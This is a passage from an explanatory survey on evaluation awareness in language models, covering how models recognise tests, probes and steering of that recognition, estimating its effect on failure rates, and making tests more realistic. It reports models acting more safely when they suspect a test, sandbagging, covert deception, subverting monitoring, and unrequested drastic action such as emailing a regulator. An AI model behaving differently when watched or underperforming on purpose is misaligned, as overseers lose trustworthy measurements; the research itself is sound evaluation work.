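Counting spontaneous remarks avoids priming, because the tester adds nothing to the task. Apollo Research used this method in five tests in which an agent explores a set of files and learns that its goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. In four of them, the agent could act against those people, for example by disabling a monitoring system. In the fifth, it took a ten-question exam and found a document stating that the developers hoped for a low score and would remove some of its knowledge if it did too well.

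A second model read each chain of thought, pulled out any sentence about being tested and gave a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to 33% of runs in one version of the exam scenario. Because that scenario openly contains an exam, the second model needed separate instructions to distinguish remarks about the exam questions from remarks that somebody was testing the tested model's honesty. In the four subversion tests, quick checks by people suggested that fewer than 1% of verdicts were false alarms.

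Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a test in at most 1% of runs when its reasoning was switched off, which left it no chain of thought to write in. In the subversion tests, it often remarked that someone might be checking whether it would stick to its assigned goal, but Apollo Research found no transcript in which it named the behaviour under test, such as copying itself to another server.

Models can mention tests less often even as they get better at recognising them. Souly and colleagues found that, in their research-sabotage scenarios with reasoning on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the Opus model was slightly more accurate when asked to distinguish the scenarios from real use, by two to three percentage points in some settings.

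The two measures diverged much more in the next release. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rate at which the model identified a test when asked after the interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four fifths.

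These figures also count against the priming objection. Opus 4.5 missed seven tests in eight, so the question alone was not enough to make it answer "test".

When asked whether it is being tested, a model may give an answer that doesn't match what it recognised during the task. The question may raise a possibility the model never considered while it was, for example, fixing a bug. If the question comes at the end, the model can draw on clues that appeared only after it made the decision being tested. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, either because the thought never reached its written reasoning or because training has made such remarks rarer.

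The *Model Organism* study shows that training can make a model mention tests less often in its reasoning while it still behaves differently when it recognises one. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a marker to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, the share of runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test question fell from 34.5% to 17%, while the marker appeared in 99.7% of the answers.

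Li and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which a model recognises tests when asked directly as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unasked. The rate at which the model remarks on being tested gives the lower bound. For Opus 4.6 on the UK institute's tests, these bounds would put $r$ between 2.3% and 45.5%, a range too wide for most claims about failure rates. The upper bound also assumes that the model answered honestly.

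### Which cues give a test away

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify 400 prompts and explain each answer. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations concerned either formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or obviously invented material, such as mock websites. In the models with roughly 12 billion parameters, that share was about 60%, and about 35% of the explanations relied on the purpose of the prompt or recall of a known benchmark.

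A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the researchers also traced which words in the prompt drove the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of words and symbols accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one, which is consistent with the larger model drawing on more of the context. The trend comes from a handful of models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems whose tests inform release decisions.

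Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could name the benchmark a transcript came from. In EvalDetectBench, one request for a financial spreadsheet included the line "We will also grade your final message". Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the line as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work is also reviewed. Removing multiple-choice formatting would not remove this kind of cue.

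Both model size and instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affect how well a model can tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested 37 open models on the chat transcripts of Needham and colleagues. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

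### What linear probes find in open models

A probe looks for signs of test recognition in the model's activations, without asking the model any questions. In the simplest kind, the researcher runs pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test, then subtracts the average activations for one set from those for the other to get a direction $v$. For a new prompt with activations $a$, the score is the dot product $a\cdot v$, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

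Nguyen and colleagues built several such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They preferred the one built from pairs of answers to questions about whether the model was being tested. It reached an AUROC of 0.816 on questions from an existing dataset, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length. A probe trained on bare yes-or-no answers, with no mention of tests, reached 0.682, so part of the signal is unrelated to testing. The researchers also used the same dataset questions to choose the best layer of the network, which inflates the result.

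They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts meant to reveal deception. It classified 100% of the prompts in one set as test-like, 94% and 81% in two others, and 37% in the last. The researchers suspect that the last set scored lower because its prompts are short and describe realistic situations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) repeated the approach in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It used 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

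On the honesty benchmark, the probe's score for each prompt barely correlated with how aware the model's output seemed. The coefficient was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a random direction correlated at least as well. This is weaker evidence than it first appears of a difference between what models represent and what they write. All the prompts came from one benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation for any measure to pick up.

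A more basic objection is that the probes may detect a benchmark's format. Devbunova tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the format of prompts separately from their origin. She collected benchmark questions and real users' requests, had another model rewrite many of the requests as benchmark questions, and added conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. She trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from real requests, and another on all four groups.

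| Prompts | Origin | Usual probe: share flagged as tests | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a benchmark | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests | Real use | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect a particular layout in the requests. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe, which rules out style as the explanation.

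Devbunova takes the last column as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer gives it away, but a probe that flags all the conversational prompts may instead have learned features specific to that dataset. Those prompts are only the opening lines of dialogues, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell from an opening line that it belonged to a test. Checking what the probe learned would require running it on test prompts from sources not in its training data. When Devbunova ran both probes on two well-known sets of harmful requests, neither flagged a single prompt.

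The objection also applies to asking models directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested 32 open models on classifying the prompts in Devbunova's four groups. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on the ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.508 on the four groups, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. These two models had been judging the transcripts mostly by format. Nobody has published the same comparison for frontier models, which seem to rely more on context.

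### Whether a probe can expose hidden recognition

A model might recognise a test and deny it. Li and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer honestly, and the scores can expose only some dishonest answers. A model that always gave the opposite of its true belief would have an AUROC well below 0.5, which would show that it can tell tests from real use. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5, the same as one that could not tell the difference. A model cannot reach 0.89 by pretending, so a high score is stronger evidence that a model can recognise tests than a score near 0.5 is that it cannot.

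Probes should help, because a model cannot easily misreport its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. A dishonest model would produce this pattern, but so would a confused model whose activations still contain some information about the prompt's source. To distinguish the two, researchers need a case where they already know what the model recognised.

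The marker in the *Model Organism* study was meant to supply such cases. The researchers built their detectors on the original model, which attached no meaning to the marker. They then used the trained model's activations, recorded before any marker appeared, to predict whether the marker would follow. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. A method that translates activations into words reached 0.717. Another, which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632.

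Scores varied widely around these medians. The best probe scored 0.794 on real users' conversations but 0.527, close to guessing, on a set of prompts designed to trigger awareness. Four probes built from contrasting prompts, following Heidari and colleagues, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

The choice of marker may partly explain these poor results. The marker appeared on 99.7% of the standard multiple-choice set mentioned above but on only 5% of prompts from a well-known set of harmful requests, although the original model's reasoning had suggested on 14% of those prompts that someone might be testing it. The trained model had learned to flag exam-like questions and largely ignored suspicious intentions, so a detector that correctly identified broader awareness would have had some of its correct answers scored as errors. The study also covers only one model. Even so, all three methods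 were unreliable at detecting when the model recognised an exam question, which is about the easiest kind of recognition to detect. Outside evaluators cannot try these methods on most frontier models because they have no access to the activations.

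## Finding out whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Recognising a test biases the measured failure rate only if it also changes the model's behaviour. A designer who has estimated $r$ and $q$ therefore still needs $b_R-b_T$, the model's failure rate when it believes it is in real use minus its failure rate when it believes it is being tested.

### Why sorting runs by suspicion misleads

Sorting test runs by whether the model wrote that it suspected a test, then comparing the failure rates, can give a wrong estimate of $b_R-b_T$. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) provides an example. The researchers gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as drafting a phishing email, and had a second model label passages of the reasoning as aware or unaware of a test. QwQ-32B carried out the request in 16.4%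 of the cases with aware passages and 38.8% of those with unaware ones.

Models complied with harmful requests less than half as often when they suspected a test, but Abdelnabi and Salem think this is because the requests behind the unaware passages were less harmful. As with the robot tasks in *SayDo*, a blatantly harmful request can prompt both a refusal and a suspicion of a test. When the researchers strengthened or suppressed awareness on the same type of request, they saw no significant change in how often the models complied. They add that the second model may have misjudged long or partly compliant answers, so they could have missed a real effect.

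A model may also decide what to do before it remarks that it might be in a test. In one labelled passage, the model reasons that the user may be testing its compliance and that it should stay firm and refuse. It may already have been going to refuse, and added the suspicion as one more reason.

To separate these possibilities, the researcher has to control whether the model recognises the test in each run. They can do this by changing the prompt, the model's written reasoning or its internal activations.

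### Changing the cue

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 313 harmful prompts under eight sets of surrounding information, for a total of 42,568 responses. They wrapped each prompt in a role-play jailbreak that told the model to act as a character without ethical limits. In one comparison, the only difference was a memory containing the five most recent test items. With this memory, the share of runs in which the model recognised an evaluation in its reasoning rose from 21.7% to 55.3%, and the share of safe responses rose from 35.9% to 64.1%.

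A memory of five ordinary user interactions had no similar effect. When the researchers also told the models that nobody was evaluating them, the share of safe responses fell from 64.3% to 49.6% with the test memory and from 36.1% to 26.1% with the ordinary one. All of these conditions included background on safety evaluations and a prompt to consider the situation, which probably raised the recognition rates.

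*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used shorter cues. It gave 35 open models 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, in their original form and with four kinds of framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%.

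If these statements worked by changing whether the model believed it was in a test, they should have moved compliance in opposite directions. Instead, both made the models more careful, perhaps because both draw attention to the consequences of the answer. Compliance under the two statements differs by only one percentage point on average, and this is the comparison most relevant to recognition. An academic framing left compliance at 18.1%, so not every added framing has an effect.

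The effects differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. One of the two statements lowered one model's compliance by 44.3 points, while calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's by 30.1 points. The result also depended on how the responses were scored. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect when a language model judged the responses, but only one did when a keyword search was used.

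The researchers checked that these shifts were not noise by running harmless prompts unchanged. Compliance differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83. The wording therefore had a real effect, but this does not establish that it worked through a belief about testing. Fewer refusals also need not mean more harm. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outright refusals over 2,587 matched pairs of requests fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request was hypothetical, but clear compliance stayed at about 11% and ambiguous answers made up the difference.

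The framing experiments changed behaviour without changing the task, so benchmark formatting cannot explain all of the effect, even though the study found that many models classify transcripts by their format. But the models best at telling test transcripts from real ones were the least affected by framing, with a correlation of −0.79 that held after the researchers controlled for model size. A high detection score is therefore a poor reason to assume that $b_R-b_T$ is large.

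A cue can also fail to change whether the model recognises a test, and an unchanged failure rate then doesn't show whether recognition affects behaviour. Designers can check for this with the model that writes a marker when it recognises a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, telling this model that it was in an evaluation raised the marker's frequency from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, the same statement raised it only from 0% to 6.3%. The marker may work less well in agentic tasks, but a designer who skipped this check could mistake the effect of a failed cue for consistent behaviour.

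### Editing the stated reasoning

A researcher can also leave the prompt alone and change what the model has written so far. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes doing this by inserting text at the start of the chain of thought. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so it continues as if it had written the inserted text itself. Since the query is the same with and without the insertion, any difference beyond chance must come from the insertion.

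Fan and colleagues inserted a fixed statement that the model was under evaluation. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points across the 17 models, and QwQ-32B's rose from 9% to 98%. They conclude that recognising an evaluation directly causes models to behave more safely.

That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared the inserted statement only with no insertion. Any opening that steps outside the role-play might break the jailbreak, and a statement about evaluation may suggest caution as well as testing. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which studies how reasoning affects answers to logic and arithmetic problems, handles a similar problem with a placebo, an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged. Here the placebo could be a sentence of similar length and tone about something other than testing.

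OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning in a joint study of covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed awareness of the test from the reasoning, and less common when they added it. Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo, describes the same pattern in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025).

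This finding makes the study's main result harder to interpret. The researchers had trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across more than 180 test environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also became more aware of being tested, which by itself lowers the rate. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says awareness may partly explain the smaller drop, but warns that the two measures are not directly comparable.

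Removing a model's awareness that it is being tested will tend to understate the effect of recognition, because the clue that made the model suspicious is still in the prompt. The model can notice it again or may never have stopped acting on it. Adding a statement of awareness can overstate the effect, because it puts a thought into a run where the model might have had no reason for it.

Knecht and colleagues, whose work the *Model Organism* study summarises, found a much weaker effect. In open reasoning models, they added and removed remarks about being tested, and the answers changed little, if at all. The effect seems to vary greatly with the model and task, so a developer can't rely on an estimate from someone else's experiment.

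### Steering, step by step

Steering changes the model's internal state directly, without editing the prompt or the written reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem used it as follows.

1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organisation, and the other an obviously fictional one, such as a web address containing "mock".
2. A second model marked passages in which the tested model reasoned about being evaluated, and passages in which it simply worked on the task.
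3. They averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe to separate the two kinds. The best probes were right for 93% to 95% of the passages held back from training. The probe's weights give a direction $m$ that points towards awareness.
4. They searched the model for the 800 rows of weights that pointed most nearly along $m$, and changed each row $w_k$ by the rule

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \alpha\,m$$

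A positive $\alpha$ strengthens awareness and a negative one suppresses it. Changing the weights alters the activations indirectly. More commonly, researchers alter the activations directly by adding a multiple of the direction to them while the model runs.

5. They checked that awareness had moved. On HarmBench prompts, the share of QwQ-32B's answers showing awareness fell from 22.9% to zero under suppression and rose to 54.7% when they strengthened it.
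6. They measured behaviour on 150 pairs of tasks that asked the model to use a tool for something harmful, such as forging a transcript from either "Stanford University" or "Test University". Any non-empty use of the tool counted as compliance, which avoided relying on a second model's judgement.

| Model | Institution named | Suppressed | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
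| QwQ-32B | Fictional | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fictional | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.3% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Fictional | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more with harmful requests as their awareness of being tested increased, as one would expect if they believed that tests have no consequences. A test would therefore overstate how often these models misbehave in use. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when the researchers suppressed its awareness, so a test would make it look safer than it is.

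The Qwen3 result is hard to interpret because compliance rose both when the edits strengthened the model's test awareness and when they suppressed it. If the edits had changed only the model's belief, compliance should have risen in one case and fallen in the other. The small rise under strengthening may be chance, since 2.1 points is about three tasks out of 150. But the suppressing edits were up to five times as strong as the strengthening ones, with $\alpha$ reaching −0.35 compared with 0.07, so they may have disturbed more than awareness.

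To check whether steering gives the right answer, researchers need a model whose behaviour in real use they already know. In the *Model Organism* study, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, notes in Python code showing what kind of data a variable holds, during evaluation but not in real use. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Steering it towards real use made the type hints rarer even when the prompt still mentioned that company, as expected if steering works.

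Hua and colleagues derived the steering direction from the same 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues later used for their probes. Heidari and colleagues steer a model by scaling such a direction to the typical size of the model's activations and adding a multiple of it to those activations during the run.

The drop in type hints is good evidence that steering can recover hidden behaviour, at least where the link between belief and behaviour is simple. Hua's model had learned one clear rule in training, but an ordinary model may have picked up many weak associations between tests and caution. No one can check the ordinary model's steered behaviour against a known answer, either.

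Steering in random directions is another useful control. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of harmful answers to HarmBench prompts by about 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards real use lowered it by about as much. Random directions of matched size had no such effect. In three other models, steering only one layer had little effect on results in a transcript-classification test, so a null result may just mean the steering was too weak.

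Evidence from Claude is consistent with an effect but doesn't establish its size. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's 2025 work among the studies in which steering changed safety-related behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's 2026 documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That evaluator had good evidence of a high $r$, which is a reason to measure $b_R-b_T$ but gives little indication of its value.

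### Whether steering changes only belief

A steering direction may represent more than the model's belief that it is in a test. If the direction overlaps with whatever makes the model refuse, suppressing it will also reduce refusals directly, and the experimenter will mistake this for an effect of the belief.

To test this in QwQ-32B, Feng and colleagues compared each neuron's activity in sentences where the model wrote that it was being tested with its activity elsewhere in the same chain of thought. They then held the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences at their ordinary average level. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs included a remark about testing before the intervention, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

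Refusals in QwQ-32B also became rarer, including in runs where the model never mentioned a test. To find out why, the researchers repeated the intervention while protecting the part of it that affects refusal. If the intervention changes a layer's output by $\Delta$, and $u$ is a direction of length one associated with refusal, they applied

$$\Delta' = \Delta-(\Delta\cdot u)\,u$$

which leaves the output along $u$ as it was. About half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about testing stayed rare. The researchers estimate that the written remarks themselves explain only 4% to 10% of the fall. Roughly two fifths remains, which could reflect unspoken belief or further side effects.

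The half that came back is not necessarily an error in the steering method, because recognition could change behaviour through neurons that respond to signs of a test and push the model towards refusal. But holding such a neuron at its average also removes its push when it responds to something else, such as an obviously harmful request. The experiment shows that a fall in refusals under steering can't be read directly as $b_R-b_T$.

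The results for QwQ-32B depend heavily on the method. When Fan and colleagues told the model that it was under evaluation, it became far safer. When Feng and colleagues suppressed its awareness of being tested, it refused less, which also suggests that this awareness makes it safer. But when Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed that awareness, it carried out fewer harmful tasks, which suggests the opposite.

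The tasks differ, and the models' beliefs about them may differ too. Abdelnabi and Salem's steering also changed how often the model treated the scenario as unreal, which on their own requests ranged from 7.3% when they suppressed awareness to 71.2% when they strengthened it. In that experiment, the belief that the scenario was unreal may have affected the model's behaviour more than the belief that it was being watched. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues for distinguishing between kinds of awareness in this way, and links compliance to whether the model frames the test as a test of its capabilities. It recommends reporting how often each framing occurs, because the overall rate of awareness combines framings that have different effects.

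Another objection is that a suppressed model is not the model that customers will use. Strong steering can break a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths. A broken model can look safe, because an agent that does nothing destroys no data. Researchers can check for this damage with general tests of ability, and Feng and colleagues found no change in accuracy on such tests after their intervention.

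Even with perfect suppression, the measured failure rate can differ slightly from the rate in use. Suppression brings $r$ close to zero, so the measured rate approaches $b_R$, but the rate in use also depends on the real sessions that the model mistakes for tests. The two rates are close when $q$ is small, but a developer who wants to claim a failure rate for customers should still estimate $q$ and correct for it.

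Finally, steering may stop the model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one. The model then behaves the same way with and without steering, the measured effect is near zero, and the designer wrongly concludes that the model's belief about being tested doesn't affect its behaviour. Montoya and colleagues found runs in which Hua's model wrote type hints without mentioning a test, so unspoken recognition can affect behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Beam remarks on testing at similar rates in safety evaluations and in real traffic, except on jailbreaks, but these rates can't rule out unspoken recognition.

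Feng and colleagues used a probe to look for unspoken recognition before the model had written anything. Holding 30,000 of the selected neurons at their average lowered the probe's score by 1.98, compared with 1.07 for an equal number of random neurons. The intervention therefore seems to weaken an internal signal, but more than half of the drop also occurs with random neurons, and the result depends on how well the probe detects recognition.

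### Sandbagging

In a capability evaluation, the same designs show whether recognising the test lowers a model's success rate. The o3 chemistry test showed that a model can deliberately fail when it finds a reason to. There is less evidence that models do this without such a prompt. Fan and colleagues note that much of the research covers limited settings such as multiple-choice tests, and that many studies relied on human intervention to bring out the deception. OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to add sandbagging to its Preparedness Framework as a research category in April 2025.

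A higher score in a sandbagging experiment is easier to interpret than a change in a refusal experiment, because disturbing a model can easily make it start or stop refusing but rarely makes it better at chemistry. If the score rises when a researcher suppresses the model's awareness of being tested, and equally large random changes to the model don't have this effect, the model was most likely hiding its ability. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the suppression may have failed or the test may have given the model no reason to hold back.

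The unchanged accuracy that Feng and colleagues reported falls into this second group. It gives no sign that their models underperformed on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks involve no threat like the one in the note o3 found, so the result is little evidence of how models would perform on a test of dangerous knowledge whose outcome could delay a model's release.

### Estimating the effect

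Changing the cue is the most practical design for a tester without access to a model's activations. The tester writes two versions of each task. One removes the suspected cue, and the other keeps it but rewords something irrelevant, as a placebo. The agent runs both versions of every task equally often, and the scorer doesn't know which version it is judging.

The tester must count every run, including those in which the agent noticed the test anyway. Those runs may involve the strangest tasks, so dropping them would bring back the original problem. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to treat empty or unreadable results. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* scores them as non-compliant, then repeats the analysis without them. The effect was larger when they were scored as non-compliant.

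Let $P_k$ and $r_k$ be the failure and recognition rates with the cue kept, and $P_c$ and $r_c$ the rates with it cut. Each failure rate is a mixture of $b_T$ and $b_R$, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$b_R-b_T=\frac{P_c-P_k}{r_k-r_c}$$

Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It requires that the edit affects behaviour only by changing recognition. For example, if the edit also removes a warning that someone is logging the agent's actions, the estimate includes the effect of the warning.

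Suppose the coding agent that can delete files has 1,000 runs in each version, with these invented results:

| Version | Recognised as a test | Destroyed data |
|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | 80% | 12 runs (1.2%) |
| Cue removed | 30% | 32 runs (3.2%) |

The failure rate rises by 2.0 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.012\times0.988}{1000}+\frac{0.032\times0.968}{1000}}\approx0.0065$$

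so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points. Removing the cue changed recognition by 50 points, and dividing by 0.5 gives a $b_R-b_T$ of 4.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.6. This corresponds to failure rates of about 0.4% when the agent believes it is in a test and 4.4% when it believes the use is real.

If the agent mistakes 10% of real sessions for tests, its estimated failure rate with customers is 4.0%, with an interval from 2.4% to 5.6%. A developer could not then claim a rate below 1%, even though the original test nearly supported that claim.

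With 250 runs per version and the same rates, the tester would see three failures in one version and eight in the other. The interval for $b_R-b_T$ would then run from about −1.1 to 9.1 points, which includes no effect. This method is also rather rough with so few failures. All these intervals treat runs as independent. If the 1,000 runs come from only 20 tasks, the tester should compare the versions task by task, and the interval will usually be wider.

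The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the recognition rates, which are the least certain numbers in the table. If removing the cue really lowered recognition by only 25 points, the estimated effect would double. The rise in failures from 1.2% to 3.2% doesn't depend on any measure of recognition, so a tester should report it separately.

The formula can also expose a bad assumption. In the memory experiment by Fan and colleagues, unsafe responses fell from 64.1% to 35.9% as stated recognition rose from 21.7% to 55.3%. Dividing the first change by the second gives a $b_R-b_T$ of 84 points, which would make $b_T$ slightly negative, an impossible failure rate. The memory may have made the models more cautious in some other way, or they may have recognised more tests than they said they did. Averaging 17 different models could also distort the result. A tester who gets an impossible value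 should look for the cause before using the estimate to correct anything.

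## Making tests harder to recognise

Correcting a failure rate after a test requires estimates of recognition that are hard to get, so designers also try to keep the system from recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to do this: making the test environment resemble real use, limiting what a model learns about evaluations in training, and suppressing its awareness of being tested, for instance by steering.

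Designers can make a test more realistic by improving an artificial scenario or by building the test from real usage. Artificial scenarios can cover dangerous situations that haven't yet come up in practice, and outside testers can write them without access to private data. Real usage supplies convincing detail, but only about things users already do. Limiting what training teaches could stop a model from learning the cues that reveal a test, but only the developer can do this.

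### Rewriting artificial scenarios

Simple edits can make a single prompt harder to recognise as a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a method by Xiong and colleagues (2025), who used a probe to score how test-like a prompt looked and then had a model rewrite it without labels, formatting and similar cues. Deceptive answers from the frontier models of the time fell by an average of about 25%, and honest ones rose by about 13%. The original prompts had apparently made the models look less honest than they would be with users. But the rewritten prompts were also shorter and looser, which may have affected the answers regardless of how test-like the prompts looked.

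An agent sees much more than one prompt. Many developers test agents with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, follows a short written brief. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. These inventions are often the weak point. Souly and colleagues saw auditors create suspiciously convenient tools and return obviously fake results.

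Anthropic built a filter for such cues and found it hard to calibrate, because some cues are a necessary part of the test. A model may become suspicious when given unusual authority or access to sensitive information, but evaluators can't test whether it abuses these without providing them.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the tested model to make the test harder to recognise. At each step, the auditor drafts four possible actions. Another copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. After two rounds of revision, that copy picks the most convincing action, and the test continues with it.

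The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the tested model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a real one. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%. Refinement raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Even after refinement, Opus 4.8 ranked the real transcript as more realistic in 93% of pairs.

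Replacing the simulated software around the model with real software also helps. When the researchers ran the tested model inside its developer's commercial coding harness, the win rate on coding scenarios rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but reached at most 3% for the four other models. In a related project, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that recognition had little effect on that behaviour, though the models still picked out most of the tests.

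The win rate is an unreliable measure. Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness* that models judge a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair. Tests also looked more realistic when measured by win rate than when the same judge scored transcripts one at a time. The gap was 4 to 7 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge and 28 to 45 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

More realism can also change what the test measures. The more realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues followed their briefs less closely, most of all with GPT-5.5, where the score for following the brief fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was mostly drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never produced this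 combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits. It had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary ones, but it often went along with harm buried in routine work, even after flagging the problem in its own reasoning.

If the failure rate changes after a test is made more realistic, the change doesn't measure the effect of recognition alone. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage by Gemini agents to near zero. Either the older tests overstated sabotage, or the new ones gave the agents less reason to attempt it.

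### The UK institute's alignment tests

The case study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute shows how testers can separate the task from its surroundings. The team intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and used them to build a copy of its tools and the way it manages a conversation on top of Petri. The tested model plays "Claude Internal", a research assistant at Anthropic, and gets a task such as writing training data or choosing a monitor for another model.

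Each scenario combines four settings: the behaviour the research is meant to change, the research method, whether the work would alter the tested model itself, and whether a user is present. The team can change one setting at a time to see which affects the tested model's behaviour.

To check the environment, they took logs of their own staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise the task in each session, and ran the same tasks through the copy. Because the tasks matched, the models acting as judges had to rely on the surroundings to tell real sessions from test sessions. In this comparison, the best judge was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced its own test sessions, so differences in writing style may have misled some judges. A judge that did worse than chance may have noticed a difference and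 misread it.

The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable as tests, although Sonnet 4.5 rated the new sessions as less test-like than ordinary Petri sessions in 74% of pairs. In their reasoning, the models often cited the high stakes, which the designers could not remove without changing what they were testing.

Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try another approach, so the last branch of the conversation can contain fewer remarks about being tested than the model made overall. The team therefore reports rates of such remarks for the last branch, for any branch and averaged over all branches.

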